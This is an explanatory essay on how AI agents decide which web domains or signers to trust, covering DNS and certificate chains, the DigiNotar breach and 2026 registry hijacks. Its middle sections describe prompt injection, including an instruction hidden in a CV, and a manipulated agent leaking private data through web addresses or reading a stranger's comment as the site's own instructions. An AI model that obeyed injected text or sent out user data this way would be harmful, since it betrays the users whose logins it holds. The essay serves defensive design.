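# Delegated and transitive trust in tool-using AI agents: should an agent trust a web domain or a signer?

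## What it means for an agent to trust a source

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to run searches, open web pages, fill in forms and call other programs. Much of what it reads comes from people neither its user nor its developer has dealt with, so someone has to decide which material the agent may rely on and where it may send data. Many developers decide both with a list of approved domains (registered internet names such as example.com). Some proposals instead base these decisions on the signer, the holder of the secret key that produced a digital signature on the content.

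Either way, the developer is using delegated trust, which means relying on another party to make a judgement for them. Putting a domain on a list delegates that judgement to its operator, the party that runs the website, not the users who post on it. Operators in turn depend on others. Trust is transitive when A relies on C because A relies on B and B vouches for C.

### From a web address to a page

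Suppose a traveller asks an agent what a visa costs, and the agent opens the fees page at consulate.example, which is on its developer's list of trusted domains. The consulate holds that name through a registrar, a company that sells registrations, and a registry keeps the master record of every name with the same ending. The agent depends on both to keep the name assigned to the consulate and to refuse transfer requests from impostors. It also depends on the consulate to renew the registration. If the registration lapses, a stranger can buy the name while it is still on the list.

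Next the agent's software uses the Domain Name System to turn the name into the numerical address of a machine. This system works by delegation. The servers for a name's ending, such as .com, point to name servers chosen by the domain's holder, often a hosting company's, and the names of those servers must be looked up too. In *Perils of Transitive Trust in the Domain Name System*, Ramasubramanian and Sirer (2005) found that a typical name depended on 46 servers on average, and that an intruder on those servers could hijack it. In slides on the same work, Sirer and Ramasubramanian traced the FBI's website to machines under the names of private companies such as Akamai and ZoneEdit. Ramasubramanian and Sirer also reported that well-documented flaws would have let an attacker hijack more than 30% of the names in two large web directories of the day, and that certain servers, especially at educational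 institutions, controlled as much as 10% of all names. These figures are two decades old, but lookup still works by delegation.

The certificate check guards against a false lookup by using pairs of keys. A site keeps one key private and publishes the other. The holder of the private key can use it to sign data, and anyone with the public key can verify that the holder signed exactly that data. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named domain or organisation. Browsers and other programs carry a trust store, a list of the root certificates they accept. An authority normally uses its root to sign an intermediate certificate, and the intermediate to sign the site's certificate. The agent's software therefore starts at the certificate for consulate.example and follows the signatures up until it reaches a root in the store. It also makes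 the server prove that it holds the private key matching the site's certificate.

At this step the agent relies on the certificate authorities in the store and on the root programs, run by browser and operating system makers, that decide which authorities the store includes. It also relies on outsiders to spot mistakenly issued certificates in the public Certificate Transparency logs, and on the issuing authority to revoke bad ones before they expire. For most website certificates, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain, not who the applicant is.

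The certificate protects the agent's connection to the consulate's site, but the agent still relies on the consulate and its hosting company to keep intruders off the server and publish the right fee. The page may also combine a fee table written by staff, comments from visitors, and an advertiser's material in a frame that loads from another site. The consulate's certificate covers staff notices and visitors' comments alike, because both arrive over the same connection. A signature on the fee table itself would not cover the comments, and it would stay valid if someone copied the table to another site.

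The last two links, the fetching tool and the model, are part of the agent. The tool reduces the page to text and may drop the borders and type sizes that show a human reader where the official notice ends and the comments begin. The model then has to read the fee correctly and treat the rest of the text as information rather than instructions.

### Five links at 99%

Suppose a chain has five links that each hold 99% of the time and fail independently. All five hold 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of the time, so the chain fails almost five times as often as any single link. With 46 such links, the figure drops to 63%. Domain names do not lead to impostors on a third of visits, so either real links are far more reliable than 99% or their failures are not independent, and probably both are true.

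The first assumption to drop is that the links in a chain of trust fail independently. A certificate authority tests control of a domain over the network, for instance by emailing an administrator's address there, so an attacker who controls the domain's DNS lookup may pass the test and obtain a valid certificate. One company may also supply both the hosting and the certificate, so a single breach could compromise both. Attackers also choose their targets, so a link that holds on 99% of ordinary visits may fail when somebody wants this traveller's passport.

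If five links each hold 99% of the time but may not fail independently, we know only that the whole chain holds between 95% of the time (if failures never coincide) and 99% (if they always do). Shared causes of failure therefore make the whole chain look slightly more reliable than the calculation above suggests, but they make one check a poor backup for another. If the lookup and the certificate check each failed independently on one visit in a hundred, both would fail together on one visit in ten thousand. If capturing the lookup also lets an attacker pass the certificate check, both would fail together on one visit in a hundred.

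### Relying on someone and trusting them

Reliance passes down a chain like this whether or not the user knows who is in it. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, distinguishes reliance from trust. Someone who relies on another party may still be able to check the result. Trust, in his sense, substitutes for missing knowledge and always carries a risk of harm. He denies that it passes automatically from one party to the next. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, had already objected to any account in which "B can effectively put things into A's set of trust assumptions" without A's consent or even awareness.

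In Christianson's everyday example, Bob gets excellent service from his mechanic, Carol, so he recommends her to Alice. Bob is honest, and he is right to trust Carol with his own car. But Carol treats him well because she would like to go out with him, and Alice gets a worse deal.

Christianson's formal argument treats trust as a rule of inference in which A trusts B about X if A believes X whenever A believes that B says X. Such trust need not be transitive, because the same words can carry different messages to different listeners. An apparent proof of transitivity overlooks this. It supposes that Alice hears Carol say X, and that Bob trusts Carol and so would believe X if he heard it. Since Alice considers Bob competent about X, the proof concludes that she should believe it too. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol holds a backup of Bob's secret key and asks Alice to tell him that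 his key is a certain number. Bob knows this to mean that Carol has destroyed the backup. Alice is left with a false belief about the key, but Bob has not betrayed her, because he told her nothing. Similarly, the moderators of a web forum may leave up a visitor's post because they and their regular readers take it as a visitor's opinion. An agent that reads the post as the operator's own statement infers something the operator never said.

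To learn the key of someone in another branch of a hierarchy of certificate authorities, a client has to assume that the authorities trust one another, so it ends up trusting the entire tree. Christianson calls this "hopelessly risky". "Hopelessly" seems too strong, since the web has relied on certificate authorities for decades, but it has done so by adding logs, audits and the expulsion of authorities to the original design.

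Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996), in *Decentralized Trust Management*, observed that in PGP, an email encryption program whose users vouch for each other's keys, if A fully trusts B and B fully trusts C, nothing follows about A's trust in C. They built a system, PolicyMaker, in which each party specifies how far its trust extends. A user could accept an authority's certificates only for small transactions, accept certificates the authority signed itself but not those from other authorities it trusts, or limit how many times trust can be passed on. An ordinary domain allowlist can't limit transitive trust in this way, because each entry admits the domain along with everything its operator allows on it.

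### Four questions in one phrase

"Trusted source" can be the answer to at least four questions, and the visa page can pass some of them while failing the rest.

| Question | What bears on it | How the visa page could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the named site? | Name lookup and certificate | An impostor has taken over the domain |
| Who wrote the text? | The operator's records, or a signature on the text | A visitor wrote it in the comments |
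| Is it true? | Other sources, dates, knowledge of the subject | Staff forgot to update the fee |
| May it direct the agent's actions? | What the user and developer have authorised | The notice tells readers to pay today, but the traveller only asked for the price |

A domain allowlist checks the first and is often taken to cover all four.

Blaze and colleagues found that certificates mixed up the first and last questions. A certificate answers "who is the holder of this public key?", but a program that receives a signed request has to determine "can we trust this public key for this purpose?" Of the seven steps they listed for handling such a request, certificates help with the early ones, such as verifying signatures and finding a path to an authority. Each application must then work out what the named person may do. Blaze and colleagues thought this mapping from names to permitted actions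 could be as much of a security risk as the mapping from keys to names. PolicyMaker tied keys directly to actions instead. For example, one key might sign purchase orders up to $500 by itself, and up to $5,000 with a second authorised signature. This doesn't establish that the contents of an order are correct, since an authorised key can sign an order with a mistake in it.

Developers of AI models now try to answer the fourth question in training. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives every instruction an authority level and settles conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user. Text that a tool retrieves from the web has no authority of its own. But the chain of command is a target for the model's behaviour that no mechanism enforces, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that production models do not yet fully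 reflect it.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text placed in content an agent reads, meant to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. For example, a job candidate might hide a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article that warns against treating the two attacks as alike. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, a visitor's input runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never mistakes one for the other. A language model takes in instructions and data together as one run of text and predicts what comes next, and David C thinks a complete cure may never arrive.

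Even a trusted domain can carry malicious instructions. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) lists "the dynamic content of trusted websites" among the places where attackers can hide commands. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), some early attacks were simply instructions written into a Wikipedia article. As models learned to ignore these, attackers turned to messages that resemble the social engineering used on office staff. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. The company has little confidence in filters that screen incoming text, because detecting a well-made injection amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

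Hardy named the underlying fault in the 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates other programs, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing records were lost.

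The compiler's code had been correct until the staff added the new permission, and nobody had broken into the system. The compiler now held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not indicate which it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user with no right to the billing file could not direct output there.

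An agent on the visa page is in the compiler's position because it holds the traveller's logins and documents, and a stranger can use a comment to tell it what to do with them. Hardy could repair his compiler because files and permissions are separate objects that a system can tie together. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises limiting the damage with ordinary software outside the model. He likes a rule from a conversation between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Taken literally, the rule would leave an agent that has read a public web page with no more rights than any stranger on the web, so it would be safe but not much use for applying for a visa.

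### Lists for reading and lists for sending

Domain allowlists are one way to limit the damage. A reading allowlist names the domains whose content an agent may open or rely on, and a sending allowlist names the domains to which the agent or its software may make requests. In OpenAI's account of attacks, an attacker needs both a source, which is some way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as passing information to a third party. A reading allowlist limits the sources, and a sending allowlist limits the sinks. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) makes a related distinction between controls on which data may influence an action and controls on what an agent may do and on whose authority, and holds that neither can replace the other.

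Google's Chrome browser has the clearest published design for separating the sites an agent may read from those it may act on. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, which browsers use to separate sites from each other. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on read-writable ones. A gating function that has no access to web content selects the origins for each task, and the browser withholds from the model any frame whose origin is not in either set. Data from the readable sites can flow only to the writable ones. The first version tracked only the read-writable set.

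The two kinds of list overlap because opening a page also sends its address to the server, and a manipulated model can write private data into that address. Parker describes a fixed check that allows an address composed by the model only if it is known and public. Both kinds of list also check only the domain name. An open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to an outside address chosen by whoever wrote the link, can therefore lead from a listed domain to an unlisted one. Distinguishing the consulate's table from a visitor's comment would require finer labels on the parts of a page.

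Some researchers conclude that fixed lists are the wrong tool. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, locate the trouble in a mismatch: an agent's permissions stay put while its reliability changes with everything it reads. They divide its work into belief, intention and permission, and rank what feeds its beliefs by origin, with the system's and the authenticated user's instructions at the top, internal documents above the open internet, and unverified third parties at the bottom. An action may go ahead when

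trust in beliefs × trust in the plan ÷ risk of the action ≥ a threshold.

In an example of a phone agent buying tickets, Shi and colleagues set the risk at 0.9 and the threshold at 1.2. Trust scores never exceed 1, so the ratio of trust to risk can't exceed 1.11, and the agent could never make the purchase without asking the user, however good the source. That may be a sensible policy for payments, but it follows from the figures they chose and not from any measurement.

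They give two arguments against static lists. The first is that a single store of tools for agents offered more than 34,000 third-party endpoints, too many to vet by hand. This is a stronger objection to a general-purpose agent's list than to a short one for a narrow job. The second is a proof that no procedure can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break its permissions. The proof is sound, but it does not rule out allowlists, because software outside the model can refuse a request to an unlisted domain when the agent makes it, without predicting what the agent will do.

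A better argument is their example of an agent with permission to read email. The agent can use the same permission to summarise meeting notes or to pull out password-reset links. A sending allowlist would stop it from sending those links directly to an unlisted domain, but would let it send them to any listed domain where an attacker could collect them.

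## DigiNotar, 2011: one authority trusted for every website

Dutch notaries set up DigiNotar in 1998. It sold certificates for websites, issued digital signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and was one of several companies that supplied certificates for the Dutch government's online services. The major browsers and operating systems had its root certificate in their trust stores. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue certificates for Google, Skype, the CIA and dozens of other names, and someone used one of them to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

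The fullest account is *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of Fox-IT, a security company that investigated first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch interior ministry.

### Seven weeks from issue to exposure

The intruder entered the outer part of DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, after staff repaired a broken automatic daily test. The test checked issued certificates against the company's office records, and the two did not match.

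DigiNotar staff revoked the rogue certificates they could find. The interim report *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) lists batches of 128, 129 and 75 between 19 and 27 July, or 332 in all. The company then believed it had contained the incident and did not tell the government.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues later counted 531 rogue certificates in the server logs. The databases still held 332 of them, the same number that DigiNotar had revoked. The other 199 were missing from the databases. The logs recorded the names on them but not the serial numbers, which an authority needs to revoke a certificate. One of the 199 was valid for every address ending in google.com.

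Large-scale use of that certificate began on 4 August. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the attacker had most likely forged Domain Name System answers to divert users to another server. The certificate check should have caught this, but browsers accepted the impostor's certificate because it chained correctly to DigiNotar's root.

Many browsers also queried DigiNotar's revocation service about the certificate's serial number. The service returned "good" 654,313 times, because the standard at the time allowed that response for any number the authority had not revoked, even one missing from its records. The queries came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the addresses sampled outside Iran belonged to relays and private networks that people use to hide their location. The number of victims is less certain, since several people can share an address, one person can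 use several, and some older browsers sent no query.

On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from the Chrome browser on a Google support forum. Google had built an extra check into Chrome, known as pinning, for the certificates of its own sites. A browser without such a check would have shown no warning. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, seven weeks after it was issued. Luck played a large part in the discovery, because the attacker had chosen to impersonate Google, which makes its own browser.

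### Why the good certificates had to go too

Fox-IT found that the intruder had gained full administrative rights on all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers. The logs were stored on the same servers, and someone had altered or deleted records. Suspicious entries could therefore point to rogue certificates, but their absence could not rule them out. The count of 531 also covered only certificates with conspicuous names, since a rogue certificate for an ordinary Dutch law firm would have looked like normal business.

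As a further barrier, DigiNotar kept its private keys in a separate hardware device that could sign only after an employee activated the key with a smartcard. If a key had been inactive throughout the intrusion, the certificates under it would have been safe. But DigiNotar had no record of when staff used the cards, and some servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates, so their keys must have been active. The investigators made an exception only for an authority serving card payments in shops, whose smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault.

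An early date did not prove that a certificate was genuine, either. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the software might let someone copy an existing certificate with the same serial number and dates but a different public key, so a certificate dated 2010 could have been forged in July 2011. They concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, and that software makers had to remove those authorities from their trust stores.

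The rogue certificates carried valid signatures made with DigiNotar's keys, and any browser could verify them. The false assumption was that only DigiNotar's staff, following the company's procedures, could sign with those keys.

### A government that could not vouch for its own websites

On Friday 2 September, it became clear that investigators had found no proof of rogue government certificates but could not rule out misuse. The server that issued government certificates had two serial numbers that matched no known certificate. The government activated its national crisis organisation at four that afternoon, according to Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie's *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, and renounced DigiNotar's certificates at a press conference that night. The next day it took over the company's certificate operations. The interior minister, Piet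 Hein Donner, said that visitors to government sites could not be sure they were on the site they wanted.

Replacing the certificates took longer. DigiNotar had issued 57,956 across various Dutch sectors, according to the trade magazine CIO, and they secured services such as DigiD, the login citizens use for tax returns. Websites could switch within days, but automatic traffic between computers was harder to switch. The vehicle registration agency, the police, the insurers and every other business connected to the agency had to change certificates at the same time or lose contact. Payments, the railways and Schiphol airport carried on as usual.

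Microsoft announced an update that would block every authority DigiNotar owned or managed, but delayed it by one week in the Netherlands at the government's explicit request (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*). During that week, many Dutch computers still accepted certificates that the Dutch state had disowned. The delay was probably the right choice, given that DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011) reported that most government sites had come close to a blackout. It also shows how hard it is to stop relying on an authority quickly, even when everyone agrees that it has failed.

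*De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), an inquiry for the state's audit service, found no record of how many DigiNotar certificates each public body held or which processes used them. The responsible bodies had relied on an outside auditor, accredited by another organisation, to supervise DigiNotar. The auditor's last report dated from March 2011, three months before the breach. The telecoms regulator normally requested the report around August and had not yet done so. Dirkx also noted that audits of certificate authorities were always announced in advance. Each body in this chain could defer to the next, and none had examined the whole system for weaknesses.

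### Any authority for any domain

DigiNotar's customers were mostly Dutch ministries, courts, lawyers and notaries, yet a certificate it signed was enough to impersonate Google in Tehran. Browsers checked whether a certificate chained to a root in their trust store, but not whether Google had ever dealt with the authority that issued it. Any accepted authority could therefore vouch for any domain, so a site's security depended on the weakest authority, however carefully the site had chosen its own.

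Some invented figures show the scale of the problem. Suppose a trust store contains 100 authorities, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of a failure that lets an attacker obtain false certificates. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If a browser trusts 100 authorities, each with an independent 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is about 10% in a year and 63% over ten years. If only a site's own authority could vouch for it, the yearly risk would be 0.1%. If one careless authority had a 5% chance of failing and the other 99 stayed at 0.1%, the yearly total would rise to 14%. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, demanded security checks from 54 authorities after the breach, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. At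 0.1% each, 54 authorities would give a yearly risk of about 5%.

The real risk in 2011 was evidently higher, since DigiNotar was the second authority to fail that year. In March an attacker had used a partner's account with Comodo, a much larger authority, to obtain nine certificates for names including Google, Yahoo and Skype. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) recounts that an internal check at Comodo caught them almost immediately. Comodo revoked them and told the browser makers, who blocked them. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) confirms only that the attacker received one of the nine, and notes that using them would require control of the victims' domain lookups. Fox-IT later found a phrase on a DigiNotar server that the Comodo intruder had also left behind, so the two failures were probably not independent.

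Mozilla considered advising users to stop trusting Comodo, but feared that this would break a significant part of the legitimate web. It could not block only the partner, because Comodo had issued the certificates directly from a root. Mozilla therefore asked Comodo to use a separate intermediate certificate for each partner in future. Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days because it had hidden its breach, could not say what it had signed and had far fewer customers outside one country. I think this comparison is weak evidence of which company was more trustworthy beforehand, since nothing in a browser's trust store had distinguished them.

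Two other authorities, Entrust and GTE, had signed certificates for DigiNotar, so a chain of signatures could bypass DigiNotar's own root and end at one of theirs. Anyone who had deleted only DigiNotar's root would still have relied on DigiNotar through Entrust, probably without knowing it. Microsoft's *More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins* (2011) announced a second update to block six of these cross-signed certificates by name.

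### Certificate Transparency

Engineers at Google began work on Certificate Transparency in 2011, in response to these breaches. It leaves every authority able to vouch for every domain, but makes it hard to do so in secret. A certificate now normally passes through these steps:

1. A site's operator applies to an authority, which checks the application and prepares a draft certificate. The draft contains a marker that makes browsers reject it.
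2. The authority sends the draft to several public logs, which different organisations run.
3. Each log checks that the draft leads to a root it accepts, and returns a signed timestamp. This is a promise to publish the entry within a set time, currently 24 hours.
4. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the operator.
5. When a browser connects to the site, it checks for timestamps from enough approved logs. Chrome requires two for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one.
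6. Domain holders, or monitoring services they hire, search the logs for certificates in their names. If they find one they did not order, they ask the authority to revoke it.

The logs are designed so that their operators cannot secretly rewrite them. A log computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each entry, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, repeating this until one fingerprint remains, which it signs. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final fingerprint, and auditors who had kept the earlier one would notice. The structure also allows a short proof that an entry is present, about 30 fingerprints for a log of a billion certificates.

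Had browsers required all this in 2011, they would have rejected an unlogged Google certificate, and Google could have seen a logged one by about 11 July, more than three weeks before the mass interception began. The logs would also have made the clean-up easier. The intruder could delete DigiNotar's own records but not those in public logs, which are kept outside the authority, so investigators could have listed every certificate that browsers would accept.

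Adoption was slow. Chrome began to require timestamps on all new certificates in 2018, and Firefox followed on desktop computers only in February 2025.

Certificate Transparency can detect a false certificate only after it has been issued. Logs don't verify that the applicant was entitled to the certificate, and usually only the domain's holder can tell. A large company will monitor the logs, but a small consulate may not, and a false certificate for its domain could then go unnoticed despite being public. An attack that lasts an afternoon can be over before the certificate appears in a log. After detection, the certificate still has to be revoked, and the revocation has to reach the user's software. Mozilla saw this difficulty during the Comodo affair. An attacker who controls the network can block queries to the revocation service, but a browser that refused every connection without an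 answer would have cut users off from many legitimate sites.

### An agent in front of a valid certificate

If an agent in Tehran had tried to check its user's email in August 2011, with google.com on its list of approved domains, it would have given its login to an impostor. The name would have matched the list, the certificate would have led to an accepted root, and the revocation service would have returned "good". Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that someone with access to a victim's Gmail could also read stored documents and reset passwords on other services. Separate allowlists for reading and sending would both have failed, because they relied on the same check of the name.

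That attack would be much harder today against an agent that uses an up-to-date browser. But many agents fetch pages with simpler programs, and many of these check the chain of signatures but don't require timestamps from the logs. They may also use an old copy of a trust store, a problem that came up again with the authority eMudhra in 2026. Two agents with identical allowlists can therefore have quite different protection, depending on the software they use to fetch pages.

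The 2011 interception came to light because someone saw a certificate warning and told others about it. If a fetching tool responded to a certificate error by retrying with the check switched off, it would lose the protection and nobody would hear about the error. The tool should stop and pass the error to someone who can investigate.

For the few sites where a mistake would be serious, such as a bank, a developer can also specify which authority or key the agent should expect. Firefox's updater already did this in March 2011. It compared the issuer of the update server's certificate with an expected value, so Mozilla could say that the false Comodo certificates did not threaten Firefox updates. The drawback is that if the bank changes its authority without notice, the agent cannot connect until the developer updates the expected value, much as the Dutch vehicle agency could not change certificates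 until all its partners were ready.

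## The country-domain hijacks of 2026: valid certificates for impostors

In September 2026 attackers took over three country-code domains, .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa), and then obtained certificates for Google domains. They applied for the certificates in the ordinary way and passed the certificate authorities' checks. They didn't break into any authority, whereas DigiNotar's rogue certificates came from an intruder on the company's own servers.

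The main first-hand account is *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks*, which Google's Chrome security team published on 6 October 2026. Google had learned of the hijacks the week before. The attackers had changed authoritative DNS records, the entries that determine where a domain name leads, and obtained certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations' domains. They had not breached Google's systems, and Google had no reason to believe that the certificate authorities had done anything wrong.

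### Twelve certificates or thirty-two

Google named no domains and gave no total, so the published figures come from journalists who searched the Certificate Transparency logs. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) lists 12 certificates for seven Google and YouTube domains, including google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues certificates free and automatically, issued 11 of them, and ZeroSSL, a smaller service, issued the other. A Let's Encrypt employee confirmed that certificates for Google and YouTube had been issued. Domain Brief reported the same seven domains in *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains*, after a separate search of the logs.

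| Ending | Google and YouTube certificates | First logged | Time from first to last | Revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .gh | 2 | 22 September | 56 minutes | 26 September |
| .sl | 6 | 25 September | 91 minutes | One on 26 September, five on 1 October |
| .as | 4 | 27 September | 64 minutes | 1 October |

The larger figure, 32 certificates, covers every organisation. The Australian publication iTnews reached it by comparing the logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*. Cloudflare's certificate authority issued one of the 32, for a domain associated with another large technology company. CircleID noted that nobody had independently reproduced the count.

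The two figures are compatible, and if both are complete, 20 of the 32 certificates were for other organisations' domains. But The Hacker News searched only a small set of names, so some of those 20 may also be for Google domains. The total of 32 may be too low, because it depends on Chrome's list and Google could not promise that it had found every affected domain. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because Google's 12 certificates covered only seven domains and attackers may not have used every certificate.

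Google did not say whether anyone had used the certificates to impersonate a site or read users' data. It also did not say who the attackers were, how they got in or whether the three country domains were secure again. The other organisations included well-known global brands, but Google did not name them.

The first three revocations came on Saturday 26 September, which seems to be before the week in which Google learned of the hijacks. Google gave no dates for its own actions, so it is unclear who prompted the revocations. The first certificate for an American Samoan name appeared in the logs about a day after the Ghanaian ones were revoked.

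### What an authority checks

Before an authority issues a website certificate, it has to establish that the applicant controls the domain. This step is called domain control validation, and most modern methods work by challenge and response, as Google explains. For google.com.gh, a check through DNS goes like this:

1. The applicant asks for a certificate for the name and supplies a public key.
2. The authority replies with a random value and asks the applicant to publish it in a DNS record for that name.
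3. The authority looks up the record. The internet's root servers direct it to the servers for .gh, which direct it to the name servers for google.com.gh, which return the record.
4. If the record contains the random value, the authority issues the certificate.

The registry supplies the second direction in step 3. Someone who controls the registry's entries can direct the authority to their own name server, put the random value there and pass the check. The authority has no better source to consult, because the registry's records determine who controls google.com.gh.

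Other validation methods have the same weakness. An authority may ask the applicant to put the value in a file on the website, or email an administrator at the domain, but either way it has to look up the domain name to find the website or mail server. In 2017 Mozilla believed that someone had controlled the registry for .tg, Togo's country domain, for about a week and had used this weakness to obtain certificates. In the discussion that followed, Cater (2017) pointed out that a compromised registry potentially undermined all ten approved validation methods.

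Authorities now repeat the check from several places on the internet. Google led work on this defence, which guards against attackers who divert traffic on part of the network. An authority that checks from Frankfurt, Singapore and Oregon will probably notice if only one location gets a false answer. After a registry takeover, all three get the same false answer, so comparing them does not reveal the attack.

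Authorities issued all 12 certificates in The Hacker News' list on domain validation alone. They also sell certificates for which they check the applicant's legal identity, and one in Google's name would have been harder for an attacker to get. But browsers accept both kinds for an ordinary connection, so an attacker can apply for the easier one.

The 12 certificates were correct in a narrow sense, because whoever held the private keys did control those names when the authorities checked. Visitors would have been wrong to infer that the holder was Google. The authorities had relied on the same name lookup that certificates are meant to back up, so one takeover defeated both checks.

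### Signed name records

DNSSEC, an extension to DNS that lets a domain's holder digitally sign its records, offers some protection. The registry publishes a fingerprint of the holder's key, so anyone looking up the name can verify the signatures. On 17 April 2026 an attacker changed the name servers of eth.limo, a cryptocurrency service. Birge-Lee (2026), in *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack*, explains that many lookup services still had the fingerprint of eth.limo's real key in memory, so they required signatures that matched it. Certificate authorities must also verify such signatures, under a recent rule of the CA/Browser Forum, the group of authorities and browser makers that sets standards for certificates. Birge-Lee credits the rule with helping to limit the damage.

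This protection is weaker against a hijacked registry, because the attacker may also be able to replace the published fingerprint. Cached copies of the old fingerprint then help only until they expire. Many domains also have no signatures to verify. CircleID's *Registry Services* cites an October scan of Pakistan's country domain, .pk, which had recently gained DNSSEC. The scan found that one of 158,561 domains was fully protected.

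### Blocking, revoking and watching the logs

Google first blocked the certificates for its own domains in Chrome, using an emergency blocklist that the browser downloads, and worked with the certificate authorities to revoke them for everyone else. It then searched the logs for other victims, blocked those certificates too and contacted the affected organisations where it could. Arntz (2026), in *Attackers hijack country-code domains to impersonate Google and other services*, quotes Google's warning that these measures do not "reliably protect non-Chrome users". The warning also applies to any agent that fetches pages with a simpler program, which won't have Chrome's list and may not check for revocation.

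The 12 certificates were revoked an average of five days after they first appeared in the logs. The quickest revocation took about a day and a half, and the slowest nearly a week. That is much faster than DigiNotar's seven weeks, but much slower than the attackers, whose Google certificates for each domain ending all appeared in the logs within about an hour and a half.

Google advises domain holders to watch the logs for all their domains, including regional and unused ones, according to *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026). Even specialists can miss an entry. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes twelve certificates that an authority called Fina issued without permission for the address of Cloudflare's own lookup service. The first dated from February 2024, and Cloudflare heard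 about them from outsiders in September 2025, so they had gone unnoticed by Cloudflare for as long as 18 months. Fina was at fault in this case, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

### What a CAA record can do

A Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record is a DNS entry in which a domain's holder names the authorities that may issue certificates for it. Authorities have had to check for one since September 2017, according to Feisty Duck's *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory*. This check reduces the problem DigiNotar exposed, that any authority could issue a certificate for any domain. If the record for google.com.gh names only Google's authority, Let's Encrypt must refuse to issue a certificate for that name.

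A CAA record gives no protection during a DNS hijack, because the certificate authority looks it up through the hijacked DNS. An attacker who controls the DNS answers can delete the record or replace it with one that names a different authority.

The CAA record becomes useful once the rightful holder regains control of the domain. Certificate authorities may reuse a passed domain check to issue further certificates. The Hacker News reports that they can currently do so for up to 200 days, a limit that will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 10 days in March 2029. An attacker who passed a check on 22 September 2026 could therefore request a new certificate in early March 2027, more than five months later, from an authority that reuses checks for the full 200 days. Let's Encrypt reuses checks for only 30 days and plans to cut this to seven hours by 2028. A restored CAA record that excludes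 the authority blocks such requests, because the authority must still consult the record.

On 7 October all seven Google domains had a record that named only Google's certificate authority. Many organisations can't use such a simple rule. A consulate that gets its certificates from Let's Encrypt has to name Let's Encrypt in its record, which would also allow certificates requested by an attacker with a Let's Encrypt account. An extension to the standard solves this by letting the domain holder name a specific account. Google recommends the extension, and authorities will have to support it, as Feisty Duck explains.

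A CAA record does not cancel a certificate that the attacker already has, so the authority still has to revoke it.

### The registry behind each entry

Suppose an agent's developer allows google.com.gh because Ghanaian users search there. The developer has presumably considered whether Google is trustworthy, but probably not who runs Ghana's registry or how well they protect it. The entry still depends on them. During the hijack, an impostor could have passed both the name check and the certificate check, as happened in Tehran in 2011.

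Domain holders also depend on their registrar. Someone who gets into a holder's registrar account can redirect that holder's domains. That access is narrower than control of the registry, which allows someone to redirect every domain under the ending.

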